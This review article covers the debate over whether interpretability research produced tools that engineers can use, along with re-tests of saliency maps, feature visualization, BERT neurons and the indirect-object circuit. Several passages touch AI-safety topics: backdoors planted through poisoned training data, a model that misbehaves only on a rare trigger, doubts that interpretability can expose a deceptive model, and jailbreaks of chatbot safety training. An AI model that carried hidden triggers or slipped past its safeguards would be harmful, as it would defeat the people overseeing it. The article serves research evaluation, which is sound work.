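# The critique that interpretability research produced few tools useful to engineers

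## What interpretability tools are and how their usefulness can be judged

Interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind image classifiers and chatbots. Engineers train a network on many examples instead of writing it line by line. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are mostly right. Engineers can't tell how the finished network works just by reading those numbers. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, defines an interpretability method as any process that characterizes an AI system's computations in terms a human can understand.

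In 2022 and 2023, several researchers, including some who worked on interpretability, argued that the field had produced very little that engineers could use. The chief critics were Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT and a co-author of that survey, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher. Judging their criticism requires defining some terms and deciding what "useful" should mean.

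### The main tools

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number, called its activation. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* gives the simple example of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, in which neurons in early layers respond to lines and curves in particular positions and neurons in late layers respond to entire digits.

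Saliency methods mark which parts of an input influenced the output, usually as a heatmap laid over a picture. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied one to a classifier that had learned from a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. When the classifier labelled a picture "horse", the heat fell mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. Cutting the tag out weakened the "horse" verdict considerably. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". (This classifier was an older kind of model, not a neural network. A neural network that the researchers tested on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider.)

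Feature visualization produces a new picture instead of marking up an existing one. A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation of a chosen neuron. The resulting picture can mislead. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a neuron whose picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward-curving edges. When the researchers had the program make several deliberately different pictures for that neuron, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward. The neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture, and one of the real photographs that activated it was of a spoon. Another neuron in the same network responded to cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call a neuron with several unrelated triggers polysemantic.

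A circuit is a set of connected network components that carry out one task together. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one in the image classifier InceptionV1, where a car-detecting neuron takes input from earlier neurons that detect wheels and windows. Its weights make it respond to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part. Tracing such connections is typical of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal parts into an algorithm humans can follow. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety: A Review*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe its aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. But people use the term loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four senses, including a strict one that requires a claim about causes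 and another that refers to a cultural movement among researchers.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal activations. For example, to test whether a language model registers the tense of a sentence, a researcher could record its activations on a few thousand sentences, label each sentence "past" or "present", and train the probe to tell the two apart. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain information about tense, but the model may not use it.

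Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are a response to polysemantic neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Bereska and Gavves set out, networks represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons, one for each feature. An SAE is a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations with a few features from a much larger set, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions an early success in which this approach found a combination of neurons that represented "God" in a deliberately simple network of 512 neurons.

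Trojans, also called backdoors, are flaws that someone plants in a network so that a particular trigger causes a chosen wrong output. For example, an attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker to the training data, all labelled "speed limit". The trained classifier would read ordinary stop signs correctly and fail only on those with the sticker. Trojans matter to interpretability because whoever planted the flaw knows exactly what it is, which provides a ground truth for checking what a tool reports.

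### Why a look inside was expected to help

Developers usually evaluate a model on a test set, which consists of examples kept out of training. The horse classifier did very well on its test set because the test photographs carried the same tags as the training photographs. The organizers and participants of the competition that used those photographs had overlooked the tags for years. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls models like this "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse famous around 1900 for supposedly being able to count. A classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background has the same defect, and it will fail on huskies photographed on grass.

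Räuker and colleagues pointed out that a test set is only a proxy for performance in the world. It rarely covers everything a model will meet after release, and bad solutions can still score well on it. They argued that interpretability lets people search for flaws without having to guess in advance what those flaws are.

AI safety researchers also worry about models that behave well in testing and badly later. In an interview with Filan (2023), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Casper described an extreme case that he credited to the researcher Paul Christiano, in which a language model produces a destructive output only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen because it is extraordinarily hard to factor. No tester could find that input by chance, but someone who could read the model's internal mechanism would, at least in theory, have a much better chance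 of finding the problem. Filan replied with a result he had heard from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that in the worst case someone can plant a backdoor in a two-layer network so that finding it is as hard as solving a difficult problem about graphs, even for a person who has all the weights.

Casper traced some of the AI safety community's interest in interpretability to 2017 and the online journal Distill, which published *Feature Visualization* that year. *Zoom In*, written at OpenAI and published in Distill in 2020, compared its approach to early microscopy and proposed spending thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and their connections. Its lead author, Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic, which continued this line of research. Casper called 2022 an inflection point, with a surge of new work and organized efforts to bring in newcomers, including REMIX, a program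 at the nonprofit Redwood Research. By early 2023, a database of papers on all kinds of interpretability held 5,199 entries.

Researchers had no agreed way to evaluate interpretability work. Olah and colleagues wrote that the field also lacked consensus on its objects of study and its methods. Some researchers wanted benchmarks, while others wanted studies with human users. Olah's group preferred to follow natural science and make small, falsifiable claims about a network. They wrote that if you understand a circuit, you should be able to predict what changes when you edit its weights.

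### Casper's three-part standard

Casper proposed to judge an interpretation by what someone can do with it. A tool should help a person or an automated process do at least one of three things, and do it competitively:

1. Predict how a model will handle new inputs, for example by finding a trojan's trigger or constructing an input that makes the model fail.
2. Control the model by guided edits, such as removing a trojan or changing one behavior without disturbing the rest.
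3. Replace the model, or part of it, with something simpler that does the same job, such as a decision tree or a short program.

These roughly cover the possibilities, since one can work on a system's inputs, work on the system itself, or get rid of it. The word "new" matters for prediction because, as Casper remarked to Filan, if you already have the data, you can run it through the network and see what happens.

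Some earlier work meets the standard on a small scale. Olah and colleagues studied neurons that detect curves, worked out how the weights produced that behavior, and then set all the weights of a substitute by hand, which mimicked the original to a significant degree. That counts as replacement, but only of one small component of an image classifier, which an engineer would not want to replace.

Casper favored this standard partly because it provides feedback. He told Filan that exploratory work can be valuable, but only indirectly, and that it is hard to know whether the knowledge was worth having until somebody applies it.

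### The dog neuron

Casper used an imaginary neuron to illustrate the difference between a weak evaluation and a good one. Suppose a researcher runs feature visualization on a neuron in an image classifier and gets a picture that looks like dogs to her. If she announced at this point that the tool works and that she has found the dog neuron, she would be relying on a guess based on her impression of the picture.

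She then runs photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more consistently to dogs than to other things. This check has some value because her guess could have failed it. But the fur-texture neuron from *Feature Visualization* would probably have passed too, because most dogs have fur. The correlation with dog pictures also doesn't establish that the network relies on this neuron when it answers "dog".

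So she ablates the neuron, which means removing it from the computation, for instance by fixing its activation at zero. The network stops classifying dogs correctly but does as well as before on everything else. The same happens with dog pictures unlike those in the training data. She now has causal evidence, and she has used her interpretation to change the model's behavior in a specific way. For Casper, this is when the interpretation starts to be meaningful to an engineer.

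Ablation is also an imperfect test. Räuker and colleagues note that the effect of disturbing a neuron can vary with the context and with which other neurons the experimenter disturbs at the same time. If the network had still recognized dogs, the researcher could not have concluded that the neuron played no part in recognizing them, since other neurons might have compensated.

### Comparison with the best simple alternative

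Passing a test like this does not make a tool worth using. Casper explained why with a parable based on a real failure in 2015, when a Google image app labelled many photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, a brilliant interpretability researcher, identifies the neurons and weights that seem responsible and supports her account with five kinds of evidence. When a colleague edits the model as her account suggests, the model starts labelling gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training photographs, notices that few of them show Black people, and has the model retrained on more representative data, which mostly solves the problem.

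The parable is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often Alice loses to Bob. One reader pointed out that Google's actual fix, still in place in 2018, was cruder than either of theirs: the app stopped labelling anything as a gorilla. But the parable does show what a tool should be compared with. An engineer with a faulty model chooses among all the available fixes, and deep understanding is no reason to prefer one if another works better with less effort. Researchers use the word "baseline" for the simpler or less laborious method that a new tool has to beat.

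Baselines can be surprisingly strong. Räuker and colleagues cite an experiment in which real photographs that strongly activated a neuron could help people predict its responses better than synthesized pictures did. It can also be hard to choose the right baseline. Anyone who looked through the horse classifier's photographs of horses would have seen the tags, which would have been easier than using a heatmap. Yet nobody had done it, and people seldom look through thousands of training pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a subtler fault in their neural network, which partly recognized airplanes by the artificial padding at the edges of the pictures. They had missed it when they inspected heatmaps by eye, and found it only after a program sorted the heatmaps into groups. Looking through the original photographs would not have revealed this fault, because the padding was added later.

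Interpretability has its best chance of being the better option for flaws that only a rare trigger sets off, because looking at the data may not help find them. Even for these flaws, Casper saw latent adversarial training as an alternative. In this method, developers disturb a model's internal activations during training until it misbehaves, then train it not to, without needing to understand the mechanism behind the misbehavior.

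### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Critics of interpretability have made claims of quite different strength, sometimes in similar words. One is that, at a given date, engineers were not yet getting practical help from the tools. A well-documented case of such help counts against this claim, and several would refute it.

Another claim is that the tools were not competitive. A tool may do what its makers promise and still perform worse than a baseline, so examples of successful use do not refute this claim. Testing it requires comparing the tool with a baseline on the same task. A tool may also win a fair comparison in the laboratory without anyone adopting it.

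The strongest claim is that interpretability could never be useful, or never for some important purpose. Past failures are only weak evidence for this forecast. Defending it requires a reason to think the obstacles will last, such as an argument that large networks contain no structure simple enough for people to understand. A participant in the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* was reluctant even to call the field "very far from being useful", because its future course was so uncertain.

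Casper made the two weaker claims, with qualifications. He told Filan that the field was "not actively and reliably producing" tools for diagnosing and fixing models, but allowed that there were good proofs of concept and some cases where interpretability was very likely competitive. He said he had "no argument in theory" against the hope that basic research would pay off one day, but he doubted it because people had been voicing the same hope since about 2017 and he had not seen remarkable progress. Segerie came closer to the boldest claim, at least for one purpose, when he wrote in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that using interpretability to check models for deception was "out of reach".

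## What critics found when they reviewed the literature

Much of the critics' case rests on reviews of published interpretability research. Casper, Segerie and others looked for tools that engineers would want and tests that engineers would find convincing.

### The survey of 300 works

In a survey first released in July 2022, Räuker and colleagues called the state of the field "largely unproductive" and wrote that it had yet to produce many methods competitive in real applications. They left out saliency methods, so this judgment concerns tools for looking inside a network. Most of the survey is a guide to the literature, sorted by the part of a network each method explains: single weights, single neurons, groups of connected neurons, or the pattern of activity across a layer.

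The critics mainly complained that researchers treated hypotheses as conclusions. They wrote that a great many studies stopped at the first step in the dog-neuron example, in which researchers run their method, inspect the output and describe what they see. Yet plausible explanations often fail simple checks, and counterexamples can be very easy to find. Even a successful test supports an explanation only for the kind of data used in it.

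Räuker and colleagues also called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". Networks are hard to interpret, so researchers tend to present single cases in which their method worked very well, often in toy models, and readers then overestimate the method. Räuker and colleagues also worried that if researchers judge methods by their best cases, the field will gradually drift towards methods that explain the simple parts of a network but not the complicated ones. They wanted researchers to choose neurons or subtasks at random, or let an adversary choose them, and to say so if a method works only in some cases.

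In support, the survey cites a dozen works in which a method performed well on only a fraction of examples. This is good evidence that best cases mislead, but it doesn't establish how many papers show only their best cases, which the survey doesn't count.

Critics also complained that interpretability had no widely accepted benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing methods, partly because its methods have different goals. Image classification had ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that drove much of the field's progress in the 2010s. Räuker and colleagues suggested planting flaws in networks and measuring how well each interpretability tool helps people find them. They also asked researchers to test whether methods scale. Their example was the capsule network, a design with some built-in interpretability that did impressively on handwritten digits but had not become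 competitive on anything harder than a standard set of small photographs.

Räuker and colleagues also wrote in the survey that exploratory work should continue, and that a number of techniques "have now proven their worth" for practical insights and debugging. This is slightly inconsistent with "largely unproductive". The most natural reading is that some methods had worked in research papers but engineers still rarely used them.

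Few of these complaints were new. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton had described the motives for interpretability research as "diverse and discordant". Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim warned in 2017 that a field without clear criteria might favor methods that appeal to intuition over methods that help. Tim Miller observed that most researchers relied on their own sense of what makes a good explanation. Cynthia Rudin urged people to build understandable models for high-stakes settings instead of explaining opaque ones, and Maya Krishnan objected that the word "interpretability" had no precise meaning when applied to algorithms.

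### Four papers from one conference

In February 2023, Casper published the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of twelve posts. He claimed in the opening post that interpretability research was not very productive, either in AI safety or at large, and might well stay that way. He admitted that he had worded the claim to be provocative.

Casper wanted to support his claim that most papers are badly evaluated without choosing the examples himself, so he searched for "interpretability" in the titles of papers accepted in 2021 at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. He found four papers, and in his judgment none of them evaluated its method in a way that an engineer would find very compelling.

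One paper measured how much each training example influenced a type of image model. It checked that the method rated examples as highly influential for themselves, a test Casper considered trivial, and that a person would see the examples it picked out as similar. The paper also used the method to flag unusual inputs, with a slight effect on average.

Another paper introduced a logical language for stating properties of models. Its only experiments measured how long it took to check such statements on decision trees. Casper granted that its authors were pursuing theory rather than trying to build a tool, but he generally agreed with a reviewer who could not imagine anyone using it.

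The third paper presented a way to speed up image models by skipping redundant patches of a picture. Casper liked the speed-up. The authors also claimed that their heatmaps were "obviously better" than those of other methods, but this was not obvious to Casper when he looked at them.

In the last paper, researchers trained networks to produce cleaner saliency maps and measured how well the maps covered the features that mattered. They compared their method with a random baseline but not with comparable earlier methods. According to Casper, they also missed an opportunity to test a practical use for the method, since earlier work had connected the same kind of training with better resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model.

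Anyone can repeat this check's selection rule, but four papers is a very small sample. If half of all interpretability papers had evaluated their methods well, a random draw of four would still include none of them about 6% of the time. The rule also selects an odd mix of papers, since it includes a theory paper about decision trees and excludes any study of circuits without the word "interpretability" in its title. Casper, who had set the standard, was the only judge. He acknowledged that one of his own earlier papers had used only proxy measures to evaluate ways of grouping neurons.

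### Casper's case against mechanistic work

Halfway through the series, Casper turned to mechanistic interpretability, particularly the line of research that began around Distill. He made four criticisms and said that each paper he named was open to at least one of them.

Casper first criticized cherry-picking. The pictures at the top of *Feature Visualization* are easy to describe, but he invited readers to compare them with pictures of random neurons on OpenAI Microscope, a website for browsing such images, which were much harder to make sense of. He had often worked with feature visualizations and said that the unclear ones were typical, though he too was judging by eye. He objected to *Zoom In* on statistical grounds. A large network contains an enormous number of possible circuits, so a researcher who looks through many of them will find some that seem to have a coherent explanation.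 Olah and colleagues presented a selection without correcting for the number they could have examined, though they acknowledged that explanations of this sort sometimes fail to generalize.

A reader defended *Feature Visualization* against Casper, who had asked why anyone needs synthesized pictures if researchers confirm them with real photographs. The reader replied that synthesized pictures can reveal which aspect of the photographs a neuron responds to. Casper accepted that the two work well together, but he would still have preferred a test on a task.

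Casper next criticized researchers for studying toy tasks. They had explained how networks detect curves, how a small network does addition on a clock face, and how components called induction heads help a language model repeat earlier text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and retrieving what came after it. Another team had explained how a model picks out the indirect object in sentences of a fixed form. A person could guess each of these mechanisms in advance, because the task was simple enough to write a short program for. Engineers use neural networks for tasks where nobody can write the program, so Casper expected that dangerous failures in advanced systems would not have such simple mechanisms. He also objected that the papers did not explain why the researchers had chosen these tasks, so readers could not tell whether a team had tried ten tasks and reported only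 the one that worked.

The third criticism, which follows from the second, was that the methods scaled poorly. Explaining even these simple mechanisms took a lot of expert labor. Casper thought the hard part was forming a hypothesis about the mechanism, which resembles writing a program to match a given behavior, a notoriously difficult problem in computer science. Researchers could avoid this problem on toy tasks because a person could supply the hypothesis. He concluded that automating this step was the only kind of mechanistic work the AI safety community should prioritize. One commenter thought this standard was too strict and proposed that it would be enough for human labor to grow much more slowly than the network.

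Casper argued that mechanistic interpretability had not proved useful. It had been central to AI safety research for years, yet he could not name a competitive tool from it that engineers used on real problems.

Showing that a published circuit is real does not answer Casper's criticism, because he wrote that all the papers he discussed made fairly compelling cases for their explanations. He praised the curve-detector and clock-arithmetic studies as so thorough that they left little room for doubt, and said the indirect-object study had good ablation tests. He called exploratory work, including work on toy models, necessary, but objected that it made up most of the field's effort and that researchers did not always separate it clearly from work with a direct bearing on safety.

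### Six achievements by other methods

To make the last charge vivid, Casper asked his readers to imagine hearing that mechanistic researchers had studied circuits meticulously and, as a result, had managed to

- reverse-engineer an image generator and repurpose it so that people could control what it draws;
- identify and remove neurons responsible for biases and for weaknesses to adversarial examples;
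- find and label the categories of input on which networks tend to fail;
- debug a model well enough to make far fewer errors in a high-stakes type of setting;
- discover hundreds of "copy/paste" attacks, in which pasting one picture into another changes a classifier's answer;
- rediscover trojans in a network.

Casper asked readers how impressed they would be if research on circuits had produced six particular results, all of which researchers using other methods had already achieved. He argued that all methods should be judged by the same standard, and he suspected that the AI safety community had been admiring results from circuits research that it would have ignored from other sources.

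The list is weaker evidence against interpretability as a whole than against its mechanistic branch. Finding and removing the neurons behind a bias counts as interpretability under the survey's definition, and an engineer might find it useful.

It is also unclear how many of the six would pass Casper's own standard. Segerie reviewed several of the underlying papers in an appendix to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. In the image-generator study, Bau and colleagues outlined the trees in generated pictures of churches, found the units most responsible for those regions and switched them off, which made the trees disappear. Segerie could imagine filtering pornography this way, but wondered why anyone would train the generator on pornography. He proposed the same alternative to removing biased neurons as Bob does in Casper's parable.

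The debugging result came from Redwood Research, where a team led by Daniel Ziegler built a classifier to catch descriptions of injuries. On ordinary test data, the team reduced the share of injuries it missed from 2.5% to 0.003%. But people with a software tool could still find sentences that fooled it. Each sentence took them 26 minutes to find instead of 13, while the team had hoped to make this many times slower. The project used interpretability only to highlight the words that most affected the classifier, so that people could try replacing them. Segerie called this technique "quite underwhelming". The six papers show that researchers elsewhere were attempting more practical tasks, but Segerie doubted that some of their methods beat the simplest alternative.

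### Segerie's post

Segerie published his post in August 2023, after rereading Casper's series. The post started as a reply to Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, who had listed twenty ways interpretability might reduce risks from AI. Segerie disagreed with most of them. His broadest objection was that, whatever one wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". He warned readers that he had erred toward making his claims too strong.

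As part of his evidence, Segerie noted that no interpretability technique was publicly known to be in use in a leading deployed model such as ChatGPT. The image generator Stable Diffusion had a safety filter that only measured how similar a picture was to each item on a list of forbidden concepts and blocked it if the similarity exceeded a threshold. Segerie found this crude and took it as a sign that interpretability had nothing more convenient to offer. He had also run two hackathons on models that rely on misleading cues, as the horse classifier did. He strongly encouraged participants to use interpretability, but none did, though he conceded that this was weak evidence.

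Segerie also looked at how researchers had made their discoveries. Nanda had given induction heads as an example of how interpretability could help predict sudden gains in ability. Segerie replied that researchers could see that gain without interpretability by regularly asking a model during training to copy a random string of words. The model fails for a while and then succeeds. Interpretability only added the finding that induction heads appear at the same time. People had also found ways around the safety training of chatbots by trying different prompts, and other researchers had automated such attacks without interpreting the models' internals. Segerie suspected that the AI safety community would have "gone wild" if the same attacks had come from studying circuits.

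Some of this criticism is now out of date. Segerie argued that people do not learn new facts from a network's internals, citing a study of the chess program AlphaZero that had tested only for concepts people already knew. Schut and colleagues have since extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. In a later review of his own *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie wrote that some of its claims were now incorrect and that he had come to see the research as more feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. He was still happy to have written it and stood by its view of priorities.

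Those priorities take up much of the post, and they are largely independent of whether the tools work. Segerie thought interpretability attracted too many newcomers, many of whom would do more good in AI governance. At one training program in June 2023, 14 of 16 final projects were about interpretability. He feared that it could give developers a false sense of control. He also doubted that it could expose a deceptive model, partly because the model might not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. Someone could accept all of this and still find interpretability tools useful for debugging.

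Segerie also argued that interpretability was dangerous because it helped developers build more powerful AI. He wrote that the discovery of induction heads had already led to better network designs, and that other researchers had made language models run faster with a technique very similar to the logit lens, an interpretability tool that reads a model's provisional answer from its middle layers. If he was right, this weakens his main claim, because interpretability had given engineers something useful, although not the safety tools he had in mind.

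### How far reading papers can go

The reviews are fairly strong evidence on questions such as whether researchers compared their method with a baseline or tried it only on handwritten digits, because anyone can check the papers. They are weaker evidence on whether engineers use the tools, since a company can use a method without publishing anything about it. They also can't show which method would have won a comparison that nobody ran. That takes an experiment, like the one in which Casper and colleagues tested tools on planted trojans.

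The charge of cherry-picking is especially hard to verify because a paper seldom records the cases its authors left out. Nobody has counted how common it is. The closest figure comes from Nauta and colleagues (2023), who found that one in three of the papers they analyzed offered only anecdotal evidence for its method. That figure is an imperfect measure of cherry-picking, because anecdotal examples can be typical and a paper with many measurements can still use a task chosen to favor the method.

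The critics were judging their own field. Casper co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it is hard to dismiss his criticism as an outsider's misunderstanding. But he also had his own methods to recommend. The copy/paste attacks on his list of achievements were his, and he was an author of two of the seven critical works he recommended. The apparent consensus among critics therefore came partly from the same few people writing several times.

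Hase and Shen reviewed similar papers in *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers* and were more positive. They reported clear progress. For example, researchers could identify concepts that certain neurons represent and find the training data that influenced a prediction. They also found a lot of duplicated effort, because researchers at vision, language and general machine learning conferences mostly did not cite one another. Their verdict doesn't really contradict Casper's, because they asked what the methods could now do, while he asked whether an engineer should prefer them to something else.

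### The critique in 2025 and 2026

Critics still make much the same argument, some more bluntly. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) described the returns on more than a decade of research as "roughly nonexistent". They reviewed five lines of work, from feature visualization to sparse autoencoders, each of which had caused excitement and then run into problems. However, these five cases are not a representative sample of the research.

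Hendrycks and Hiscott also gave a reason to expect the failure to continue. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. An interpretability researcher might answer that an engineer fixing one fault needs an explanation of only that fault. Hendrycks and Hiscott would presumably reply that short explanations leave out rare cases, where many of the risks are. They still wanted researchers to look inside models, but preferred representation engineering, in which researchers identify patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them. Hendrycks works on this method himself, and it also counts as interpretability under the survey's broad definition.

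Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wrote that the number of success stories was rising fast, but that people in the field were used to responses ranging from skepticism to dismissal. Some interpretability researchers now make the criticism themselves. In early 2026 Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, cited Casper and repeated several of his points: simplified tasks, small models, too few comparisons with other approaches, and "grading on a curve". They also blamed incentives, because researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering.

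Orgad and colleagues reported that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. This figure is hard to interpret, because authors who submit to such a workshop presumably care more about practical use than most, and one reviewer's objection was enough for a submission to be counted. They also cited a more telling study by Mosbach and colleagues, who examined how other researchers cite interpretability papers. Most citations were for the papers' ideas rather than for changes to how anyone trains, designs or evaluates models. Unlike Hendrycks and Hiscott, Orgad and colleagues thought interpretability was already useful in many situations, though they admitted that their examples were a relatively small fraction of the literature.

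*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count so far, covering 617 papers on explaining models from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The researchers had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each paper, and agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. Of the papers, 77% proposed a new method and only 11% included a study with human users. But 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model, and 76% demonstrated or discussed a practical benefit. This looks better than Casper's zero out of four, but the comparison is loose because the language model recorded what authors claimed without judging the quality of their tests, and papers that only discussed a practical benefit were counted with those that demonstrated one.

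Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked people who had used the methods, which the earlier critics had not done. Of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said explanations had helped significantly in a recent project, and another 32% said they had helped moderately. People who had found the methods useful may have been more likely to respond. Most respondents had used feature attribution, the family that includes saliency methods, which Casper considered unlikely to matter much to engineers. And 44% of respondents said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good.

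## Re-tests of published explanations

A literature review can show that a paper offered weak evidence for an explanation, but finding out whether the explanation is wrong requires testing it again. Several teams have tested published explanations and methods on typical cases, on new data, or on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing for a tool to find.

### Heatmaps of random networks

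A saliency map should show what a trained network relied on, so it should change if someone destroys what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, an image classifier. They replaced its weights with random numbers, block by block from the output end, until nothing learned remained after 17 steps. At each step they redrew the maps and measured how closely they resembled the originals.

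Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced the same heatmaps however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Two others passed the test: GradCAM, and the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. Results were mixed for methods that multiply the gradient by the picture, such as integrated gradients. The bird in one test photograph remained visible in the heatmap after several blocks of the network had been scrambled, because the multiplication carries the picture into the heatmap. But the heatmap's signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately.

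Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorize its training pictures but does no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a network, gave very similar results. Someone who judges a heatmap by whether it outlines the object could therefore accept a method that ignores the classifier. Such a method is useless for debugging, because a heatmap that doesn't depend on the network's weights can't reveal a fault in them.

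The test results for particular methods are less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they depend on the images used. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the correct object, produced heatmaps that looked different from those of a random network, and passed as easily as the plain gradient. Photographs of a single bird may be a poor test, since almost any heatmap will cover the bird. But engineers mostly work with ordinary photographs, for which nobody knows the correct heatmap.

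The same problem has turned up with newer tools. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted social emotions. Méloux and colleagues wrote that similar reports are common in interpretability, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

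This strengthens the critics' complaint that researchers accept explanations because they look right, and extends it to the tools of mechanistic interpretability. It doesn't show that explanations of trained networks are false, just as the salmon didn't show that brain scans of living people are worthless. Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against other explanations of the same computation. They also warn that for some common questions it may be impossible to identify one correct explanation.

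### Synthesized pictures and real photographs

Casper asked why anyone needs feature visualization when real photographs are available, and he doubted that the published pictures were typical. An earlier experiment bears on both points. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict the responses of feature maps in InceptionV1. A feature map is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture. For each feature map, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The example images were synthetic in some trials and real photographs in others.

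With synthetic images, the ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With real photographs, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Feature visualization gave people information about the network, but the photographs, which the researchers had included as a baseline, gave them more.

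The experiment by Borowski and colleagues gives less support to the charge of cherry-picking. It compared feature maps chosen as especially easy to interpret, mostly by Olah's group, with randomly chosen ones. People did slightly better on the hand-picked maps, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, it suggests that typical pictures can be nearly as informative as the published ones, even if they look messier.

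The task was also easier than most real uses. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the feature map's responses, because the researchers wanted to measure the best that people could do. They did not try showing synthetic and real images together, which is how defenders of feature visualization recommend using it.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the data

Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. When they used questions from the website Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs, so the neuron seemed to respond to song titles.

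They then repeated the search with sentences from Wikipedia and from novels. The Wikipedia sentences that activated the neuron most strongly began with a date and described a historical event, while those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who had searched only one of the three collections would have been confident of an explanation that the other two contradict.

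Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 25 neurons at random and had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set held a neuron's top-ranked sentences or random ones. Both people found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, but for only 14% of the random sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Random combinations of neurons gave patterns about as often as single neurons did (82%), so finding a pattern is poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

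The study traced the illusion partly to BERT's similar activations for sentences with similar content. If one sentence activates a neuron strongly, others like it probably will too. Each collection also covers a narrow range of English, so each contains a different group of similar sentences. People's readiness to see patterns strengthened the illusion. One annotator found a pattern in 56% of the sets, while another found more patterns than there were sets.

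Some of the apparent meaning was real. In 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs the researchers examined, the word became either steadily more common or steadily less common as the neuron's activation rose, in all four datasets. That share is small but far above what chance would produce. The researchers recommended checking an interpretation on several datasets, which takes little effort.

### Mary, John and the bottle of milk

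The best-known circuit in a language model has had more re-tests than most. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences that break off just before the indirect object, the person who receives something. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the text stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary". They proposed that the model follows a three-step algorithm:

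1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier words to later ones. Some of these heads detect that "John" is repeated. Others use that information to keep attention away from "John", and heads called name movers then copy "Mary" to the output.

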